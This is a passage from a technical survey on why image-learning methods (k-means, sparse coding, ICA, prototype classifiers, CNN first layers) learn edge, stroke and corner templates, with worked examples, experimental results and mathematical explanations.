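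Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues tested their method on photographs using 300,000 whitened patches of 12 by 12 pixels and 256 prototypes. They normally start training from k-means centroids, but here they used random noise so that the result could not come from k-means. They judged 197 of the 256 filters (77%) to be Gabor-like and found the rest harder to interpret. That share is close to the 74% of oriented filters in Bell and Sejnowski's set, but the comparison is loose because neither figure comes from fitting a Gabor formula and measuring the error. The caution about whitening applies here too, since the kernel depends on the same squared distance as k-means.

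In both experiments, about a quarter of the dictionary's filters don't look like anything recognizable. The system uses them along with the others, so describing either dictionary as "a set of edge detectors" leaves them out.

### Does k-means only work because patches are small?

In the review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) question whether k-means would do as well on larger inputs. They conjecture that it nearly matches more sophisticated learners only because patches have few dimensions. A large training set may cover nearly all the edges common in 6 by 6 patches, in which case a list of prototypes is enough.

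The reason is that k-means needs many more templates than sparse coding when patches contain several edges. Suppose 40 templates cover the single edges in a patch. Sparse coding can describe a patch with two edges by adding two of those templates, but k-means needs a separate centroid for each of the 780 possible pairs. This makes little difference for small patches, which rarely contain more than one edge, but larger patches usually contain several. The weak results with 12-pixel patches are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because Coates and colleagues kept the number of templates at 1,600 as they increased the patch size.

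Bengio and colleagues offer a second explanation. The classifier's input is the sum of the patch codes in each quadrant, so it combines many centroids even when each patch is assigned only to its nearest one. The triangle encoding adds to this by letting several centroids respond to the same patch. Its nine-point advantage over the hard encoding on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation, which is compatible with the first.

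### Patch dictionaries in 2026

Recent work treats the appearance of edges in learned dictionaries as settled and uses the methods as tools. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) includes Olshausen and Field's dictionary learning among the four methods in its comparison of energy-efficient codes. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses two dictionaries, one of Gabor filters built from a formula and one learned from data, on whole 28 by 28 images of digits instead of patches.

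In *Pre-Warm*, Martnishn (2026) tested whether a patch dictionary gives a neural network a better start. The network has two convolutional layers, the first with 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels. Martnishn filled 16 of these filters with principal components, k-means centroids or copies of random patches, left the others random, and then trained all of them as usual. Martnishn ran each variant with eight random seeds and compared it with a fully random start.

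On CIFAR-10, principal components raised accuracy from 74.4% to 75.4%, while k-means raised it by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. On photographs of house numbers, k-means did better than principal components, with a gain of 0.6 points. Copied patches made no significant difference on any of the colour datasets. The patches were centred but not whitened, which may have hurt k-means on photographs. On ResNet-20, a deeper network, all three dictionaries did worse than the random start.

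Martnishn also proposes to choose between the two dictionaries by their reconstruction error on the first batch of patches. With the usual squared error, k-means could never have the lower error, because 16 centroids span a space of at most 16 dimensions and 16 principal components give the smallest squared error possible in any such space. The accuracy figures do not depend on this rule, because Martnishn tested both dictionaries on every dataset. They suggest that a dictionary learned without labels gives at best a small initial advantage to a network later trained on labels.

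### Edges without labels, and classifiers without a choice

Labels are unnecessary for edges to appear. Olshausen and Field, Bell and Sejnowski, Coates and colleagues, and Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues all obtained them from patches alone, with several different goals. These results do not show that a program needs edges to recognise objects. In the system of Coates and colleagues, the centroids were fixed before the classifier was trained on any labels, so that training could change the weight given to each feature but not the templates themselves.

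The accuracy figures also don't isolate how much the edge templates contribute. On CIFAR-10, a classifier on raw pixels reaches 37.3%, compared with 79.6% with 4,000 centroids, but it also lacks the thousands of nonlinear features and the pooling. Comparing raw and whitened centroids comes closer, since only the whitened ones are sharp edges, but whitening also changes the distances that the encoding uses. A fair test would replace the edges with other templates and keep everything else the same, or use the labels to learn the templates from the start.

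## Classifiers that learn small-patch prototypes: strokes, arcs and corners

A classifier can also learn its templates and its decision rule together, from the same labels. In *Classification-by-Components* (2019), Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues trained a network that does this, with small printable images called components as its templates. A component belongs to no class, so it can count in favour of a 7 and against a 0, whereas a prototype in older classifiers usually stands for one class, such as "a typical 7". The idea of components comes from the psychologist Irving Biederman, who proposed that people recognise objects by their generic parts. A handwritten 1, for example, must have a vertical bar and no curves, but a serif at the top or a stroke at the bottom is optional because people write the digit in different ways.

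### From components to a class score

Each component is a grid of pixel values between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, it is as large as the input image. The network passes the image x and each component through the same small convolutional network (CNN), a stack of learned filter layers, and compares the two outputs. This gives component k a detection probability dₖ between 0 and 1, which equals 1 if the outputs are identical. In the digit experiments, dₖ is the dot product of the two outputs after scaling both to length 1, with negative values set to 0.

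For each class, the network also learns three probabilities per component, which add up to 1. The first, r⁺, is the probability that the component matters and must be present. The second, r⁻, is the probability that it matters and must be absent, and r⁰ is the probability that it is irrelevant. The score of a class is

p(x) = Σₖ [dₖ rₖ⁺ + (1 − dₖ) rₖ⁻] / Σₖ (1 − rₖ⁰)

A class's score is the average agreement between the network's detections and the components the class requires or forbids. A required component with detection probability p contributes p, and a forbidden one contributes 1 − p. Suppose the detection probabilities are 0.9 for a vertical bar, 0.2 for an arc and 0.5 for a serif. If the class "1" requires the bar, forbids the arc and ignores the serif, its score is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. A class that requires the arc and forbids the other two scores (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.27. The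 network computes each class's score separately, so the scores need not add up to 1, and an image can score highly for two classes.

Training lowers the loss max(0, best wrong score − correct score + 0.3), which reaches zero once the correct class leads by 0.3. The components, the probabilities and the CNN all start from random numbers and are trained together. The loss has no term that favors components that look like real images.

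The network can use the absence of a component to recognise a class. With ten components the size of a whole digit, it almost always learned one typical digit per class. With only nine, it learned none for the 1 and recognised it mainly by the absence of an 8. This makes sense because an 8 has the most white pixels on average and a 1 the fewest. Both versions used a four-layer CNN and reached 99.32 ± 0.09% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

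### Eight patches for ten digits

For the patch experiment, Saralajew and colleagues used eight components and reduced their size to 7 by 7 pixels. A patch of this size fits into a digit image at 22 by 22 positions. A two-layer CNN turns the patch at each position into a list of features, and the network compares this list with the features of every component. It keeps only the highest value in each 3 by 3 block, which leaves a 7 by 7 map of detection probabilities for each component. The network then computes the class score at each of the 49 positions, with separate requirements for each position, and takes a weighted average. Every class has two complete sets of requirements, and the network uses the higher of their two scores.

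This network reached 97.33 ± 0.19% accuracy, so it made about four times as many errors as the networks with whole-digit components. Patch size may not be the only reason, because its CNN also had two layers instead of four.

After training, the eight components resembled parts of digits, such as strokes, arcs and line endings. Nobody had specified these parts by hand, but Saralajew and colleagues chose the number eight with a particular set in mind: four quarter circles and lines in four directions. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier limited to eight components can learn roughly the parts a person would have picked, but not that digits divide naturally into eight parts.

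The network measures similarity between CNN outputs, so a component that looks like an arc may also match patches that look nothing like an arc to a person. The identity that turns a nearest prototype into a strongest filter still applies, but to the CNN outputs rather than the pixels, so multiplying a printed component with a patch will not generally give the network's response.

### A 4 with a few extra pixels

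Saralajew and colleagues trained two versions of the patch network, one that learned a weight for each of the 49 positions and one that weighted them all equally. To see what a class requires, they drew each component at the positions where it must be present or absent.

The version with learned weights used very little of the digit. For a 4, it required a corner at the left and no stroke at the top or bottom. The requirements for a 9 were similar, but included a stroke at the top. Once the correct class led by 0.3, checking more places would not have lowered the loss.

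They then ran an algorithm that searches for a barely visible change that makes the network misclassify an image. Starting from a 4 with a score of 1, it brightened a few pixels where a 9 has its top stroke. This changed one position in the detection map, which was enough to lower the score for 4 and raise the score for 9, so that the image counted as both. The printed requirements explain this error well, since the main difference between the two classes was whether they had a top stroke.

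With equal weights, the network learned requirements that look like whole digits when drawn, because a class could reach a full score only by matching everywhere. This did not make the network harder to fool, and even the unaltered 4 scored only about 0.8. The search algorithm fooled it by adding faint noise to the background, which reduced the contrast of the strokes. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that both versions rely on CNN features that are highly sensitive to background changes. The component pictures can't show such a weakness, because it lies in the CNN, which processes the pixels before the comparison.

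### Comparing pixels directly

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, also built versions without a CNN, which compare the components directly with the pixels. They first corrected a flaw in the class score. If every r⁺ and r⁻ shrinks to a hundredth of its value and r⁰ takes up the rest, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor and the score stays the same. The digit 1 in the example above would still score 0.85, although its bar and arc would be 99% irrelevant. A table of the learned probabilities could therefore be misleading. The corrected version drops r⁰ and gives each class a set of weights over the components that sum to 1, so an irrelevant component has a weight near zero.

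With 20 whole-digit components and no CNN, the original score reached 81.8% accuracy on MNIST and the corrected score reached 87.4%. A related model that could require components but not forbid them reached 77.3%. It was trained with a different loss, so its ten-point gap from the corrected score may not be due to forbidden components alone. A network of the same type whose weights can take any value reached 92.2%, but those weights are hard to interpret.

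The largest gain came from changing the measure of distance. Under the ordinary Euclidean distance, a prototype is a single point in patch space. The tangent distance replaces it with a whole family of patches:

d(x) = min over θ of ‖x − (w + Wθ)‖

Here w is a template, the columns of W are further learned patches, and θ sets how much of each to add. The distance is measured from x to the closest patch that can be made this way. If w is a vertical stroke and one column of W is its horizontal derivative, adding a little of that column moves the stroke slightly sideways. A single component can therefore cover small shifts or rotations for which k-means would need several centroids. With this distance and 12 columns per component, the corrected model reached 95.9%.

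These accuracies are all for whole-digit components. Saralajew and colleagues also trained a patch model with the tangent distance, using 7 by 7 components with four columns each. The model slides each component over the image and keeps only that component's best match. For the digit 7 it learned two sets of requirements, one for the American way of writing it and one for the European. For the American 7, a component shaped like the digit's upper right corner must be present and two round ones must be absent, which helps to rule out a 9. For the European 7, a cross like the one made by its middle bar, a line ending on the left and an upside-down T must be present, and curves must be absent.

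This is better evidence for stroke and corner detectors than the 2019 experiment, because the comparison uses the printed patch directly. However, the model keeps the best match from anywhere in the image, so "upper right corner" describes the component's shape, not its required position. The printed picture also shows only w, although every patch in the family matches equally well. Since w could be any member of the family, two identical models could have different pictures.

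### Digits give strokes, photographs give edges

The patch classifiers learned strokes, whereas most of the dictionaries trained on photographs consisted of edges. Labels could explain this difference. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, provide a more direct comparison because they trained the same kind of learner, a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine, on both kinds of image without labels. On MNIST, many of its 200 templates looked roughly like pen strokes. On 100,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels from photographs, its 400 templates were oriented and Gabor-like. The inputs also differed in size, since the digits were whole and the photographs were cut into patches. But because the learner found strokes in whole digits, the small size of a patch is not what produces them.

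A pen stroke in MNIST is a bright line a few pixels wide on a black background. A 7 by 7 patch usually contains both sides of the stroke, so a line filter suits it. The border of a tree trunk in a photograph separates two regions that are often wider than the patch, so the patch contains one change from dark to bright, which suits an edge filter. MNIST digits are always bright on dark, so a learner needs no templates with reversed contrast.

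The choice of learner may matter in a similar way. Martnishn found that k-means centroids gave a network a better start on both MNIST and house numbers. Martnishn's explanation is that a few centroids can represent stroke-like patches, whereas patches of natural scenes fit a low-dimensional linear model, which principal components provide. The house-number results support this explanation more than the MNIST results do, because on MNIST randomly copied patches helped about as much as centroids.

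The strokes a classifier learns reflect the handwriting it was trained on at least as much as its learning algorithm. Claims that a network trained only on digits has discovered the basic elements of shape therefore call for caution.

### Why corners are rarer

Corners are common in digits and in photographs of buildings, but single-layer dictionaries seldom contain them, largely because of how the methods that learn these dictionaries measure error.

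In a black 7 by 7 patch with white lines one pixel wide, a corner whose arms run from the centre to the left side and to the bottom has 7 white pixels. A horizontal line through the centre also has 7, and the two patterns share 4, so their squared distance is 7 + 7 − 2 × 4 = 6. A horizontal line one row lower shares no pixels with the central line, so their squared distance is 14. If k-means already has a centroid for the central line and can add one more, a centroid for the lower line would reduce the squared error by 14 on each patch that contains that line, but a centroid for the corner would reduce it by only 6 on each corner patch. Straight lines are also usually more frequent. K-means will therefore tend to assign centroids to lines at every position before it assigns one to a corner.

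Sparse coding benefits even less from a dedicated corner template, since it can add a short horizontal template to a short vertical one. If the two templates have length 1, don't overlap and each have a weight of 1, Olshausen and Field's penalty log(1 + x²) totals 2 log 2, or 1.39. A corner template of length 1 would need a single weight of √2, for a penalty of log 3, or 1.10. The reduction is small and occurs only when that particular corner appears.

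When a classifier is trained with labels, a component can lower the loss by preventing confusions between classes, so even a rare corner can be worth a component if it separates two classes. That probably explains the corner in the shallow model's 7.

A second layer can learn corners without labels. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng trained another sparse network on the outputs of their first one. Most of its connections ended up close to zero, and the few strong ones joined edges that continue each other in a line or meet at an angle. They then showed the network pairs of lines at many angles, as Minami Ito and Hidehiko Komatsu had done with macaques while recording from V2, the area that follows the primary visual cortex. Of the network's second-layer units that responded strongly to edges or corners, 17% preferred an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% in the monkeys. Learning edges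 in the first layer does not guarantee corners in the second. An ordinary Boltzmann machine, which lacks the penalty for activity, sometimes learned edges in its first layer too, but only 2% of its second-layer units preferred angles in this range.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling response properties of V2 neurons using a hierarchical K-means model*, changed k-means so that it assigns each patch to its L nearest centroids instead of one. They trained a first layer of 200 centroids with L = 3 on 14-by-14-pixel patches from Olshausen and Field's photographs, and it learned edge detectors. This layer's output for a patch is a list of 200 zeros and ones, with three ones. They then trained a second layer by running the same algorithm on these lists with L = 10. Each second-layer centroid is the average of the lists in its cluster, so each entry is the share of the cluster's patches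 in which a given edge detector was active. Nearly all the entries were close to zero. When drawn as weighted sums of the first-layer edges, many centroids looked like corners or junctions.

Two conditions seem to matter. The first layer's output has to be nonlinear, as it is when converted to zeros and ones, because two linear layers in a row can compute only what a single one can. The second layer must also allow enough units to be active at once. When Hu and colleagues retrained the network of Lee, Ekanadham and Ng with a target activity of 2% in the second layer, that layer's templates still looked like single edges, but corners and junctions appeared at 3% and 4%.

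A single round of k-means can still find corners if the data are suitable. In *Sketch Tokens*, Lim, Zitnick and Dollár (2013) clustered patches of outlines that people had drawn over photographs to separate the objects. Their 150 clusters included straight lines, corners, curves, parallel lines and T- and Y-shaped junctions. The patches were 35 by 35 pixels, much larger than those in the other experiments, which leaves more room for complex shapes. Two other choices kept shifted copies of the same line from taking up extra clusters. Every patch had a drawn line at its central pixel, and k-means compared descriptors that tolerate small shifts instead of raw pixels. In the 7 by 7 example, this tolerance would shrink the distance of 14 between the two parallel lines and make the corner a better use of a centroid. The outlines also contain no shading or texture, which would otherwise take up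 clusters.

Lim, Zitnick and Dollár then trained a classifier to recognise the 150 patterns in colour photographs. Eight patterns were considerably better than one for finding outlines, but going from eight to 150 added little. The accuracy score, which combines the share of true outlines found with the share of detections that were correct, was 0.68 with one pattern, 0.72 with eight and 0.73 with 150. Pedestrian detection, however, improved as the number of patterns increased. Adding the 150 patterns to ten simpler channels of colour and gradients reduced the rate of missed pedestrians from 17.2% to 14.7%.

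### Recent layers whose prototypes can be printed

Several recent networks replace the usual last layer, which computes dot products, with one based on distance or another measure of similarity. *Harmonic loss* is the simplest case, because the network has no hidden layer. It treats the weights of each class as a point and scores an image by its distance from that point. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares it on MNIST with an ordinary one-layer network. The distance-based network reached 92.49% accuracy and the ordinary one 92.50%. When displayed as images, the distance-based network's weights looked like digits, with values of almost zero near the border, while the ordinary network's weights were unreadable. The templates were whole digits rather than strokes, which makes sense when each class has one template and shares no parts with the others.

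Strokes reappear when the classes share features. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, based a layer on the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory that people judge similarity by common and distinctive features. An input or a prototype "has" a feature if its dot product with the feature's vector is positive. The similarity of an input to a prototype is

θ · (features in both) − α · (features only in the input) − β · (features only in the prototype)

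where the network learns θ, α and β, and each bracket measures how strongly the features are present. To make the layer visible, Doumbouya and colleagues stored ten prototypes and 20 features as 28 by 28 images and sent them through the same CNN as the digits, much as Classification-by-Components does. The trained images showed lines and curves like those of handwriting. Some prototypes combined several ways of writing a digit: the 7 had both a serif at the upper left and a bar through the middle, and the 9 had both an open and a closed loop. In the trained networks α was larger than β, so a stroke missing from the input costs less than a stroke the prototype lacks. This may be why a prototype can afford to collect optional strokes.

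The Tversky network reached 98.7%, and a network with three ordinary layers in place of the Tversky layer reached 99.1%. The ordinary network's prototypes looked like textures. This contrast does not isolate the effect of the similarity measure, because the ordinary network's prototypes pass through two more layers before the comparison. The CNN also reduces 784 pixels to 36 numbers, so many different pictures would serve equally well as the same prototype.

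Strokes also appear in descriptions of much deeper networks. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) traces how ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, learns to recognise a 7. Two of its prototypes correspond to a horizontal stroke at the upper centre and a diagonal stroke at the lower centre. Both help to separate the 7 from the 6, which has neither. The digits 1 and 9 share several prototypes with the 7 and are harder to separate from it. Because so many layers come before the comparison, calling these prototypes strokes is an interpretation of where the network responds, and Saralajew and colleagues consider such networks partially interpretable at best.

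Oursland (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, claims that ordinary networks may already tend to measure distances to prototypes, with a small output meaning a close match. He tested this on MNIST with small networks whose outputs could not be negative. When the networks set negative values to zero, choosing the class with the largest output gave an average accuracy of 56.3%, with wide variation between runs. Choosing the class with the smallest output, as one would with distances, raised accuracy to 96.5%. But when the networks used absolute values instead, the largest output gave 96.0% and the smallest 92.3%, which Oursland accepts complicates the hypothesis.

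Even if he is right, such a network need not contain a prototype that can be shown as an image. A unit that computes |w·x + b| outputs zero for every image on a 783-dimensional hyperplane in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. All those images match the unit perfectly, and most look like noise.

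## Mathematical explanations of why edges are learned

Sparse coding, ICA, k-means and convolutional kernel networks all learn mostly oriented edges from photographs, although each minimises a different objective. Theorists have therefore looked for the cause in the photographs. Correlations between pairs of pixels largely determine how strongly a learned system responds to coarse and fine detail, but they can't explain why a template occupies one part of the patch or has one orientation. Theorists explain this by the rarity of edges. Most patches contain no edge at a given place and angle, so a filter that matches such an edge responds weakly to most patches and strongly to a few, a pattern that pairwise correlations don't capture.

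### Why principal components are waves

A program that cuts patches from random positions in an image will find the same statistics in every part of the patch. The covariance of two pixels then depends only on the displacement between them. For a one-dimensional row of pixels, call the covariance σ(k − l), where k and l are positions. Mairal and colleagues show what happens when the covariance matrix multiplies a wave of frequency ω and phase φ. In real numbers, the result is

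Σₗ σ(k − l) cos(ωl + φ) = S(ω) cos(ωk + φ), where S(ω) = Σₘ σ(m) cos(ωm)

Multiplying the wave by the matrix gives the same wave scaled by S(ω), so the wave is a principal component with variance S(ω). The derivation assumes only that shifting the images leaves their statistics unchanged, so the content of the images affects only the variances. Mairal and colleagues also computed the principal components of all the patches in a single hand-drawn picture of a tiger, and got sine waves much like those from 400,000 patches of photographs.

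The result is exact only for an infinitely long row. In a very small patch, the borders matter, and the waves can look like edge or line detectors. For example, consider a strip of three pixels, each with variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.8 between the two ends. Its principal components are roughly (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), with variances of 2.73, 0.20 and 0.07. They look like a brightness detector, an edge detector and a line detector, and the second is the difference row of the Sobel kernel with its sign reversed. But they were calculated from the variances and correlations alone, without assuming that the image contains edges. Any three-pixel strip with mirror-symmetric statistics has (1, 0, −1) as a component, even if it contains only smoothed noise. An edge-like 3 by 3 template is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned anything about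 edges. On a 16 by 16 patch, waves and learned edges are easier to tell apart, because the waves cross the whole patch and a learned edge usually doesn't.

### What correlations leave open

Many different filter banks whiten patches equally well, including the waves and the spots that Bell and Sejnowski compared with their edges. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, give the general form. In the notation used earlier for whitening, where the covariance matrix is U S² Uᵀ, it is

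W = V S⁻¹ Uᵀ

where V is any rotation (strictly, any orthogonal matrix). The covariance of the outputs is V S⁻¹ Uᵀ (U S² Uᵀ) U S⁻¹ Vᵀ, which reduces to V Vᵀ, the identity matrix. V has dropped out, so the correlations can't determine it. Yet V determines what the filters look like. It is the identity for the waves and equals U for the spots. A random V gives patterns without regular structure, and the V that ICA finds gives localised, oriented edges. For centred 7 by 7 grey patches, which have 48 dimensions, V contains 48 × 47/2 = 1,128 free numbers.

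In the whitening example, the two pixels have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The filters (0.51, 0.51) and (2.24, −2.24) give uncorrelated outputs with variance 1, and so do (1.94, −1.22) and (−1.22, 1.94), so the correlations give no reason to prefer either pair. In the first pair, (2.24, −2.24) is a tiny edge detector. The filters in the second pair are tiny spots, each with a surround of one pixel.

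If pixel values followed a multivariate Gaussian distribution, their correlations would describe them completely, and there would be no statistical reason for an algorithm to prefer edges. Eichhorn and colleagues note that several researchers derived filters like those of simple cells from correlations, but only by adding conditions such as spatial locality or symmetry.

### How training sets the sensitivity to each frequency

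The first layer of a convolutional network acts directly on pixels, so it can be studied as an ordinary filter bank. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how strongly such a bank responds to each principal component of the training patches. For filters w₁ to w_K and components uᵢ, the energy profile is the list of numbers eᵢ given by

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ·uᵢ)²

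A bank with large values for the slow waves is sensitive to gradual shading, and one with large values for the fast waves is sensitive to fine texture. Chowers and Weiss compare two banks by calculating the correlation coefficient between their profiles.

The profile stays the same when a rotation V mixes the filters. For example, both pairs of two-pixel filters above have the profile (0.51, 2.24). The measure thus captures what correlations can determine but not whether the filters are waves, spots or edges, so two networks with identical profiles could have filters that look quite different.

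Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11, an 11-layer network with 3 by 3 colour filters, on three image collections (CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and the celebrity portraits of CelebA). A 3 by 3 colour patch has 27 values, so each profile has 27 entries. After training, networks that had started from different random weights had profiles that correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. Correlations between the profiles of VGG11 and ResNet18, which has a different design, were 0.80 to 0.92. The trained profiles peaked at intermediate frequencies, whereas the random starting weights had about the same energy at every frequency.

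To explain this, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It applies its filters at every position, averages the responses over the image and adds them up, with no nonlinear step. Its output therefore depends only on the average filter w̄ and the average patch p̄ of the image. Gradient descent on the squared error repeats the update

w̄ ← w̄ − η(A w̄ − b)

where η is the step size, A is the average of p̄ p̄ᵀ over the images and b is the average of p̄ times the label. If w̄ starts at zero, the updates along each component add up to a geometric series. After t steps, leaving out constant factors, the sum is

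uᵢ·w̄ = (uᵢ·b) (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ)/λᵢ²

Here λᵢ² is the variance of the patches along component i, and uᵢ·b measures how well that component predicts the label. Chowers and Weiss assume that it doesn't predict the label at all, and in CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they measured correlations close to zero. This is plausible, since photographs of ships probably contain about as many patches that are brighter on the left as patches that are brighter on the right. In any finite set of images, chance still produces small correlations, and their typical size is proportional to λᵢ. Putting λᵢ in place of uᵢ·b gives the energy profile:

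eᵢ ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ)/λᵢ

Suppose η = 0.1 and there are three components, a slow wave with variance 4, a medium wave with variance 1 and a fast wave with variance 0.01.

| Steps t | Slow (λ² = 4) | Medium (λ² = 1) | Fast (λ² = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.32 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

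The slow wave leads at first because its large variance produces large updates, but it soon reaches its limit of 1/λ = 0.5, and the medium wave has overtaken it after ten steps. The fast wave has the highest limit of the three, but it takes about a hundred times as many steps to approach its limit as the medium wave does. With unlimited training, eᵢ is proportional to 1/λᵢ, so the network divides each component by its standard deviation (whitening). In this model, a peak at intermediate frequencies appears only because training stopped before the fast waves caught up.

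### How far the formula can be trusted

The proof assumes that different patches in the same image are uncorrelated, which is far from true of photographs. In Chowers and Weiss's own measurements, pixel colours still have a correlation above 0.5 at a distance of 10 pixels.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the absolute value of uᵢ·b settles at its mean as the number of patches grows. With random labels, uᵢ·b follows a bell curve around zero, so the mean and standard deviation of its absolute value shrink at the same rate, and the standard deviation stays at about 76% of the mean regardless of the number of patches. The formula therefore describes the average profile over many random labellings, and a single run of the simple network could differ substantially from it.

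Real networks nevertheless fit the formula well. Chowers and Weiss kept η constant, chose the number of steps t that best matched each trained network, and found correlations of 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 for five networks trained on ImageNet. For random weights the correlation was about 0.1. Trained first layers also partly whitened the images. Their outputs at positions 10 pixels apart had a correlation of about 0.2, whereas random filters left the correlation almost as high as in the original colours. When Chowers and Weiss amplified one component in every patch, the trained profile changed as the formula predicts.

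The more serious limitation in explaining edges is that every filter in the simple network receives the same update, so if the starting weights are small, all the filters end up nearly identical. The sign of each uᵢ·b is also random, so nothing makes the waves in this shared filter line up into an edge. The formula explains the mix of frequencies in a trained first layer but not the shapes of its filters.

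### Filters that recognition does not require

The profiles may be similar because recognition needs them. Very fine detail is often noise, and very gradual shading often comes from the lighting, so a network that recognises objects might work best if it responds mainly to detail between these two scales. Chowers and Weiss tested this explanation in two ways.

They gave the images random labels, which a network could only memorise. The profiles still correlated with those from true labels at 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA. They also trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. This hardly changed accuracy or loss in the deeper networks, because the later layers compensated. A method that searched for any set of weights with a low loss would therefore not necessarily produce the usual profile. Gradient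 descent does produce it, because of the order in which it learns the components.

The experiment with the frozen first layer does not settle whether random filters would work as well if they were larger, such as 7 by 7. The first layer of VGG11 has 64 filters, and a 3 by 3 colour patch has only 27 values, so the responses of 64 random filters almost certainly contain all the information in the patch, at least before the network sets negative responses to zero. The second layer can recombine these responses into nearly any template. With 7 by 7 colour filters, 64 responses would have to represent 147 values, so some information would be lost.

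A network can adapt its first layer to a task, even though training on true and random labels gives similar energy profiles. Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by their energy in the fifteenth component and divided them into ten classes of equal size. Networks trained on these classes had profiles that no longer correlated with those from random labels. Ordinary object categories don't have this effect because they depend very little on the average strength of any single wave. The energy profile is also unaffected by rotations, so true and random labels could produce similar profiles without producing the same edges.

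### Rare, strong responses

The shape of the distribution of responses could determine the rotation V. If a response s has mean 0 and variance 1, its excess kurtosis is the average of s⁴ minus 3, which is 0 for a bell curve. A response that is 0 for 90% of patches and ±3.16 for the other 10% also has variance 1, but its excess kurtosis is 7.

Suppose two templates respond in this way, independently of each other, and a filter mixes them at an angle θ, so that its response is s = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ. The variance of s is 1 at every angle, so θ cannot be determined from correlations. But the excess kurtosis is 7(cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ), which is 7 when the filter matches either template, at 0 or 90 degrees, and falls to 3.5 at 45 degrees. An algorithm that maximises kurtosis will therefore undo the mixing and find the original templates.

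The same reasoning suggests why the templates are local and oriented. A sum of many independent contributions approaches a bell curve, and a wave that crosses the whole patch adds up contributions from more places than a local filter does. A round spot responds to edges at every angle, so it responds more often, and less strongly, than a filter aligned with one edge. In Bell and Sejnowski's measurements, kurtosis is highest for the ICA filters and lowest for the waves, as this argument predicts. The argument is informal, though, and it depends on edges being common enough in photographs to dominate the statistics.

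Kurtosis also rises in deep networks that are not trained to maximise it. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, trained the early deep network AlexNet and two newer designs on ImageNet and saved the weights at 50 points during training. At the start, the average excess kurtosis of the first-layer responses was close to zero. It rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor-like filters appeared during this rise and became sharper over the rest of training.

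The timing suggests a link, but kurtosis can rise without any edges. Eichhorn and colleagues found that even the responses of randomly rotated whitening filters to photographs roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 3. A network that only became less sensitive to slow waves, as the formula for the energy profile predicts, would probably also show some rise in kurtosis. Comparing the trained filters with random rotations that have the same energy profile would separate the effect of this reduced sensitivity from the effect of learning edges.

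### How many patches it takes to find a direction

Ricci and colleagues then asked how much data an algorithm needs to find a template by its kurtosis. They generated artificial inputs with d dimensions:

x = S(√β ν v + z)

Here z is Gaussian noise, v is a hidden direction, ν is randomly +1 or −1, β sets the signal strength and S whitens the result. The distribution of responses along v has two humps, while responses in any direction perpendicular to v follow a bell curve. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so principal components can't reveal v.

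ICA looks for a unit-length filter w that maximises or minimises the average of some function G(w·x), such as the fourth power. For these data, the average depends only on the overlap α = w·v. Whitening removes the term in α² and symmetry removes the odd powers, so the first informative term is α⁴. A random filter in d dimensions starts with an overlap of about 1/√d. In 100 dimensions that is 0.1, where the slope of α⁴ is 0.004, compared with 4 at full overlap. Random variation in the sample hides such a small slope when the algorithm starts.

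FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, replaces w with

E[x G′(w·x)] − E[G″(w·x)] w

and scales the result back to length 1. E stands for the average over the patches. For Gaussian data the two terms cancel exactly, so whatever remains comes from non-Gaussian structure. With unlimited data, Ricci and colleagues prove, a single update finds v almost perfectly, but without the second term the overlap stays about as small as at the start. With a limited sample the cancellation is imperfect, and the remainder swamps the signal.

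| Method | Samples needed, in order of magnitude | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 100 |
| Theoretical limit for efficient algorithms | d² | 10,000 |
| Gradient descent on a smoothed goal | d² | 10,000 |
| Plain gradient descent, one new sample per step | d³ | 1 million |
| FastICA, one large batch | d⁴ | 100 million |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Gradient descent, the method that trains deep networks, needs far less data than FastICA. Smoothing helps further by averaging the goal over filters some distance from the current one, where the slope is steeper. Smoothing reaches d² only if G suits the data, which is true here of the fourth power but not of the two functions FastICA users normally choose.

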